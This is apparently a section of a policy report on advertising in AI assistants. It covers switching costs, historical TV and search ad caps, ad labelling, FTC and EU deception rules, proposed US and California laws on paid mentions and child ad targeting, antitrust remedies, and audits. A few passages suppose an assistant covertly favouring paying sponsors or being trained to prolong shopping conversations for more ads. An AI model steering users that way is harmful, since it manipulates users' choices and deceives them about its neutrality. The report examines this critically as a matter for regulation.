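### Which ties would have to grow?

Memory is the most discussed reason that leaving an assistant may be hard. *Memory Power Asymmetry in Human-AI Relationships* (2025) predicts that as people share more of their lives with an assistant, leaving will become hard for psychological as well as practical reasons, and that the leading companies will gain users as a result. The paper doesn't test this. It also predicts that the effect will be weaker where people can take their history with them, which is now partly possible.

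Rivals will probably keep improving their import tools, because these attract new users as an introductory offer would. They also have an advertising motive. MediaPost's *Google Lets Users 'Import Memories' Into Gemini* (2026) predicts that imported memories will have a substantial impact for advertisers. But importing depends on export, which the old company controls. Data Transfer Initiative's *A turning point for AI portability* (2026) warns of a return to "trapping users in online services by their own data". Memory would keep people from switching as effectively as search defaults did only if companies made exports less useful or assistants learned much more that no summary can capture.

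Inattention could matter even without switching costs. If 34% of an assistant's users never considered leaving, the limit in the switching-cost model wouldn't apply to them. Showing everyone enough ads to drive away the other users would be unwise, because the company would need to earn about three times as much from each person who stayed to keep its revenue the same. But it could show more ads to the people it predicts won't leave.

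Agents and phone defaults, especially in combination, seem the most likely way for assistants to repeat the history of search. If a new phone came with an agent that asked for access to email, calendar and payments during setup, many owners would accept and never try another. If ads later became annoying, switching would mean setting up all those permissions again with an unfamiliar product. OpenAI has to persuade people to install its app, whereas Google already makes both an assistant and Android, the software on most of the world's phones. If this happens, Google may well be the company best placed to raise its ad load without losing users, though its Gemini app has so far had no ads.

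## What have regulators limited, and what could they limit?

Regulators limit the amount of advertising on some television, but no law in the European Union, the United Kingdom or the United States sets a maximum number of ads for a search engine, a social feed or an AI assistant. Rules for online advertising mostly cover how companies label ads and what data they use to target them, so a company can follow all of these rules and still raise its ad load.

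### Limits on the amount of advertising

The EU's Audiovisual Media Services Directive limits television ads to 20% of airtime. Until a 2018 revision, the limit applied to each clock hour, which allowed 12 minutes of ads. It now applies to two longer periods, 6am to 6pm and 6pm to midnight. Unless national rules are stricter, a channel that runs no ads between 10pm and midnight can run 18 minutes an hour from 6pm to 10pm. The same 20% limit therefore allows 50% more ads at the busiest viewing time.

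The United States dropped its general guidelines on television ad time in 1984. Congress later limited ads in children's programmes to 12 minutes an hour on weekdays and 10.5 at weekends. With no general limit, American cable channels averaged more than 15 minutes of ads an hour in 2013, according to the ratings company Nielsen. That suggests the European limit holds down ad time, although the two markets differ in other ways, including the strength of public broadcasters.

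The effect of a limit also depends on what counts as an ad. The EU's 20% limit excludes product placement, where a company pays for its product to appear in a programme. The American rule for children's television is stricter, and counts a whole programme as advertising if a station shows an ad for a toy during that toy's cartoon. In 2022 the Federal Communications Commission proposed fines of more than $3 million over Hot Wheels ads that ran during a Hot Wheels show.

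The closest thing in search to a cap on television ads comes from China. In 2016 a student died of cancer after trying a treatment he had found through a promoted result on Baidu, the country's largest search engine. Regulators ordered Baidu to limit promoted results to 30% of each page and to check medical advertisers more carefully. Its ad revenue in the third quarter was nearly 7% lower than a year before. The stricter checks drove away many advertisers, so the cap doesn't explain the whole drop. Baidu was growing again in 2017, helped by ads in a news feed.

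Governments can also restrict a whole category of ads. Google and Meta stopped selling political ads in the EU in October 2025 because of new transparency rules, and the UK banned paid online ads for less healthy food in January 2026. When a rule removes an ad, a search engine can usually sell its place to the next bidder. ChatGPT has fewer bidders, so more of its places might stay empty.

### Labels on search ads

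In 2002 the FTC wrote to search engine companies after a consumer group complained that they were passing off ads as results. It told them to distinguish paid results clearly from unpaid ones. In 2013 it sent another letter to 24 general and specialised search engines because the labels had become harder to notice. It asked for clearer shading or borders, and for text labels that people would see before they read the ad.

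About six months later, Google began replacing its shading with small labels, which arguably met the FTC's request for text labels but went against its request for stronger shading. The FTC has not sued a major search engine over these labels. Its letters probably helped keep some label on every ad, but they didn't stop Google from making ads look more like organic results, and they didn't address how many ads a page could have.

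Many people don't recognise search ads even when they are labelled. In 2015 Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, showed people a page of Google results and asked why the top ones were there. Only 31% of 12- to 15-year-olds who used search engines identified them as ads, as did about half of adults in other Ofcom surveys from those years. What people say in a survey may not match what they notice while shopping.

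In a 2012 experiment, Benjamin Edelman and Duncan Gilchrist changed the labels on search ads for a random group of users. People who saw "Paid Advertisement" clicked on about a quarter fewer ads than people who saw "Sponsored link" or "Ad", even though the number of ads was the same. A regulator could therefore reduce a search engine's revenue considerably by choosing the label, without changing its ad load. The search engine would then have a reason to add more ads or raise prices.

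An assistant maker may have even more to lose from a clear label. Ji and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment by Qin and others in which disclosing advertising for a product that users had asked about made them trust the AI less, because it seemed less neutral. This gives companies a reason to keep ads out of answers, but also to make any label as faint as the law allows.

### Does a paid mention in an answer need a label?

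In the United States, Section 5 of the FTC Act bans deceptive practices, and it already covers paid mentions in a chatbot's answers. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices, and leaving out a fact can be enough.

Suppose an assistant recommends a laptop because the laptop's maker paid for the recommendation. Most users would assume the assistant had chosen the laptop on its merits, and knowing about the payment might change what they buy. The company that runs the assistant would need to disclose the payment clearly, close to the recommendation. If OpenAI failed to do so, a regulator would have an even stronger case, because OpenAI has promised that ads don't influence ChatGPT's answers.

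In 2020 the loan comparison site LendEDU agreed to pay $350,000 to settle FTC charges that it had sold places in rankings it called objective. Marketing Brew's *FTC continues to bang the drum about unfair AI practices* (2023) reports that FTC lawyer Michael Atleson warned companies not to put ads in AI-generated content without making clear that they were ads.

In July 2026 the FTC proposed a policy statement with a similar argument. Under the proposal, a company may be deceiving people if it deliberately steers an AI system towards an undisclosed aim they wouldn't expect (Inside Privacy, *FTC Seeks Comment on Proposed Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy*, 2026). A disclosure buried in the terms of service wouldn't be enough. The proposal mainly targets ideological bias and state AI laws, but its reasoning seems to apply at least as well to secretly favouring a sponsor. The public comment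 period closed on 31 July.

Since 2022 the EU's consumer rules have banned search results that don't clearly disclose advertising or payment for a higher ranking, even if no one can show that consumers were misled. The rule covers searches made as a "query or other input", so it could well apply when someone asks an assistant for the best laptop.

Under either system, someone first has to discover the payment. In January 2026, six days after OpenAI announced its ads, Democratic senator Ed Markey wrote to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Snap and xAI (Senator Markey's office, 2026). In his letter to OpenAI, Markey (2026) asked whether any commercial deal would influence how ChatGPT was trained or what it recommended, and how the company would test whether its disclosures worked. The answers were due on 12 February, but a senator's letter can't force a company to reply.

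The *AI Advertising Disclosure Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would require companies to disclose when a commercial deal led to a mention, a ranking or an omission in an AI assistant or AI search feature. They would also have to disclose when a third party had paid for the data used to fine-tune the model. Users could ask whether a deal had affected any answer in their conversation, and companies would have to keep an internal register of all such deals. The bill would apply to assistants and AI search features with more than 50,000 monthly users. Representative Seth Magaziner introduced it on 25 August 2026, according to his office's *Magaziner Introduces Bill to Require AI Chatbots and Search Results to Disclose* (2026).

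The bill covers paid mentions and rankings well, but it would miss some subtler ways advertising can influence an assistant. It defines a commercial arrangement as an exchange that influences the content of a response. A company that trained its assistant to prolong shopping conversations, so that it could show more ads, might have no particular deal to disclose. The bill also sets no limit on the number of ads.

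### Targeting and children

The EU's Digital Services Act bans online platforms from using profiling to target ads at people they know to be minors, and from using sensitive data such as health, religion or sexual orientation to target ads at anyone. But the Act defines an online platform as a service that stores information and spreads it to the public at a user's request. A social network does that, but an assistant that answers one person in private arguably doesn't. The Act's extra duties for very large search engines could apply to ChatGPT's search feature, which had about 120 million monthly users in the EU in 2025, above the threshold of 45 million. Those duties include keeping a public archive of ads, but they don't include the two targeting bans, which are in a part of the Act written for platforms.

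The EU's general data protection law, the GDPR, doesn't have this gap because it applies to any company that handles personal data, including the text of a chat. A company generally needs explicit consent to use sensitive data for advertising. Someone who asks how to cope with chemotherapy has probably revealed health data even without naming a diagnosis. Markey pointed out that a company can keep ads out of such a conversation and still use the conversation to choose ads later.

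Limits on targeting don't necessarily reduce ad load, and can make ads more annoying. In November 2024, after pressure from regulators, Meta gave its European users a free option with ads that are less personalised. Some of those ads fill the screen for a few seconds before people can skip them. Less precise targeting lowers the value of each ad, so a company may try to recover the lost revenue by making people look at each one for longer.

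On 10 September 2026, California's governor approved the most detailed American law so far on ads in chatbots (GovBuddy, *SB 1119*, 2026). Companies may not use personal information from chats to target ads at children under 18. They may still show children age-appropriate ads based on their age, approximate location, device and any interest in a product they express during the session. All ads to children need a clear label. A shoe ad seems to be allowed if a 15-year-old asks about running shoes, but the company can't use the child's mention of feeling overweight to advertise a diet plan.

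The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026) describes a June draft of the bill that required measures to stop chatbots from "facilitating product advertisements during chats" with children. The final law instead regulates the form of those ads. In this respect it is less strict than OpenAI's own policy of showing no ads to users under 18.

The law defines "companion chatbots" broadly enough to include systems that give human-like responses, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over several conversations. ChatGPT may well qualify, though it is mainly a general assistant. A company that doesn't determine its users' ages must give everyone the protections meant for children, so it would be unable to use adults' chats to target ads either. Companies that sell ads therefore have a strong financial reason to check ages.

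Markey's bill, the U.S. Senate's *Youth AI Privacy Act* (2026), would go further than California's law. EPIC (2026), a privacy organisation that supports the bill, says he introduced it on 25 March. An August draft would ban companies from advertising to users they know are minors. It would also ban recommendations to minors that a financial connection with the seller has materially affected. Companies couldn't ignore obvious signs of a user's age, because the draft counts knowledge "fairly implied on the basis of objective circumstances".

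The Senate Commerce Committee approved the bill on 5 August 2026 but removed individuals' right to sue, according to EPIC's *Senate Commerce Committee Advances Youth AI Privacy Act* (2026). The FTC and state attorneys general would enforce it. The full Senate and the House must still approve the bill, and it will lapse if they don't do so before the current Congress ends in early January 2027.

Daly (2026), in *The Youth AI Privacy Act's Privacy Paradox*, objects that rules for children alone would require companies to collect more data. The criticism is fair, since a company can't treat children differently without identifying them. A limit for all users would avoid this problem but cost companies much more revenue. For ChatGPT, the Youth AI Privacy Act would make an existing policy a legal duty and remove few, if any, ads.

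Another proposal, COPPA 2.0, would extend an older children's privacy law to teenagers under 17 and ban ads aimed at them individually. Both houses have passed versions, but Biometric Update's *US lawmaker pushes AI safeguards for children and civil rights* reports that they hadn't agreed on a single text. The House version is part of a larger package that several senators have called "toothless", according to Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*.

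Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) counts about 126 chatbot bills under consideration in 37 states, although most concern issues such as self-harm and telling users that they aren't talking to a person. Utah restricted advertising early, in a March 2025 law on mental health chatbots, according to Cooley's *AI Chatbots at the Crossroads* (2025). These chatbots must label ads and, for most ads, can't base the choice on what a user tells them. The law may not cover a general assistant that people use for emotional support.

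### Market power

Competition cases might reduce ad load indirectly by making it easier for users to leave. Judge Amit Mehta had ruled that Google was an illegal monopolist in search. Tech Policy Press' *Without a Payment Ban, What Can We Expect* explains that in September 2025 he barred Google from exclusive distribution deals but let it keep paying to be the default search engine. He expected generative AI companies to put competitive pressure on Google, and he worried about harming the phone and browser companies that receive the payments. In December 2025 he limited default deals to one year.

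The judge may have been too confident in AI rivals. One estimate the article cites put ChatGPT's search-like prompts at 38 million a day in 2025, while Google handled 14 to 16 billion searches. The judge also acknowledged in the ruling that AI Overviews might have strengthened Google's position. ChatGPT has grown since then, but it has also begun selling ads. It may still push Google to improve its answers, but an ad-free rival of the same size would put more pressure on Google to show fewer ads.

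Google must also share some data with competitors. They can get a list of the web pages in its index, but only once and without Google's measures of quality and popularity, and they can get certain data about searches and clicks at least twice. The article argues that this is too little, because a single list shows when Google last visited a page but not how often it returns. The judge did not require Google to share data that it uses to train the AI models in its search engine.

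One remedy deals with advertising directly by requiring Google to disclose material changes to its ad auctions, which should make it harder to raise prices through settings such as squashing without advertisers' knowledge. None of the remedies limits the number of ads. Google appealed in January 2026, and the Justice Department and most of the states cross-appealed in February, so a higher court could weaken the remedies or reopen the question of default payments.

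The EU and the UK have tried to regulate large companies without waiting for a court case. The EU's Digital Markets Act makes designated companies offer users a choice of default search engine and let users move their data. It lists "virtual assistants" among the services it can cover, but the first designations, in 2023, didn't include any. In the UK, the Competition and Markets Authority gave Google's search business "strategic market status" in October 2025, which allows the authority to impose special rules on it. The designation includes AI Overviews and AI Mode but not the Gemini app. In January 2026 the authority proposed rules on choice screens, fair ranking and moving data.

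The GDPR already lets people who use AI assistants move the personal data they have provided, including their side of a chat, to another service. It doesn't clearly cover what a company has inferred about them. A user could therefore export a conversation about marathon training but might have no right to export the company's inference that they prefer expensive shoes.

### What would a cap have to count?

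A moderate cap helps users in one of Ji and colleagues' examples and harms them in another, so a regulator would need good evidence before choosing a number. It would also need to choose what to count. Suppose an assistant gives 1,000 responses, of which 200 are to commercial requests. It shows a single ad on 50 of those 200 and none on the rest. (These numbers are invented.)

| Rule | What the company could do |
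|---|---|
| At most one ad per response | Show 1,000 ads, 20 times as many as now |
| Ads on at most 20% of all responses | Put ads on all 200 commercial responses, with any number on each |
| Both of the above | Show 200 ads, four times as many as now |
| Ads on at most 20% of commercial responses | Put ads on 40 responses, ten fewer than now |

Only the last rule requires any change today. It is also the hardest to apply, because the company would have an incentive to classify more requests as commercial. A regulator could instead define a fixed set of shopping and travel requests and measure ads on those, as the companies that track ChatGPT's ads already do. The regulator would also need to limit the number of ads on each response, counting every product in a carousel. Otherwise a company could concentrate its ads where they are worth most, as European television channels can.

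Paid changes to an answer are harder to count than separate ads. Regulators could borrow from the rule for toy ads in children's programmes and treat the whole answer as an ad if a sponsor paid to influence any of it. This would give companies a reason to keep ads separate from answers. A limit on how much of the screen ads can fill would address larger ads, but it wouldn't work for a voice assistant.

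No cap on quantity would control prices, so OpenAI could still charge more for each ad, as Google did.

### What could an auditor check?

Regulators could start by requiring companies to publish their ad load, which would be much easier than setting a cap. The ad archives under the Digital Services Act show each ad's content, who paid for it and how many people it reached, but ad load can't be calculated from them because they don't show how many searches or posts had no ads. An assistant maker would also have to report its total number of responses, with separate figures for free users and for commercial requests.

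To find hidden influence, an auditor would need enough access to the company's systems to switch a deal off and see what changes. The law would have to require that access, because companies are unlikely to offer it. A register of commercial deals like the one in Magaziner's bill would show which deals to test. To find influence that comes from training rather than a deal, the auditor would also need to see what the company rewarded the model for.

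A new California law will require independent audits of companies that let children use companion chatbots. The audits must check compliance with the whole law, including its advertising rules, but they won't measure ad load or cover ads shown to adults. The attorney general can request an audit report only for cause, and any report the office receives is confidential, so the public may learn little from the audits about how chatbots advertise.
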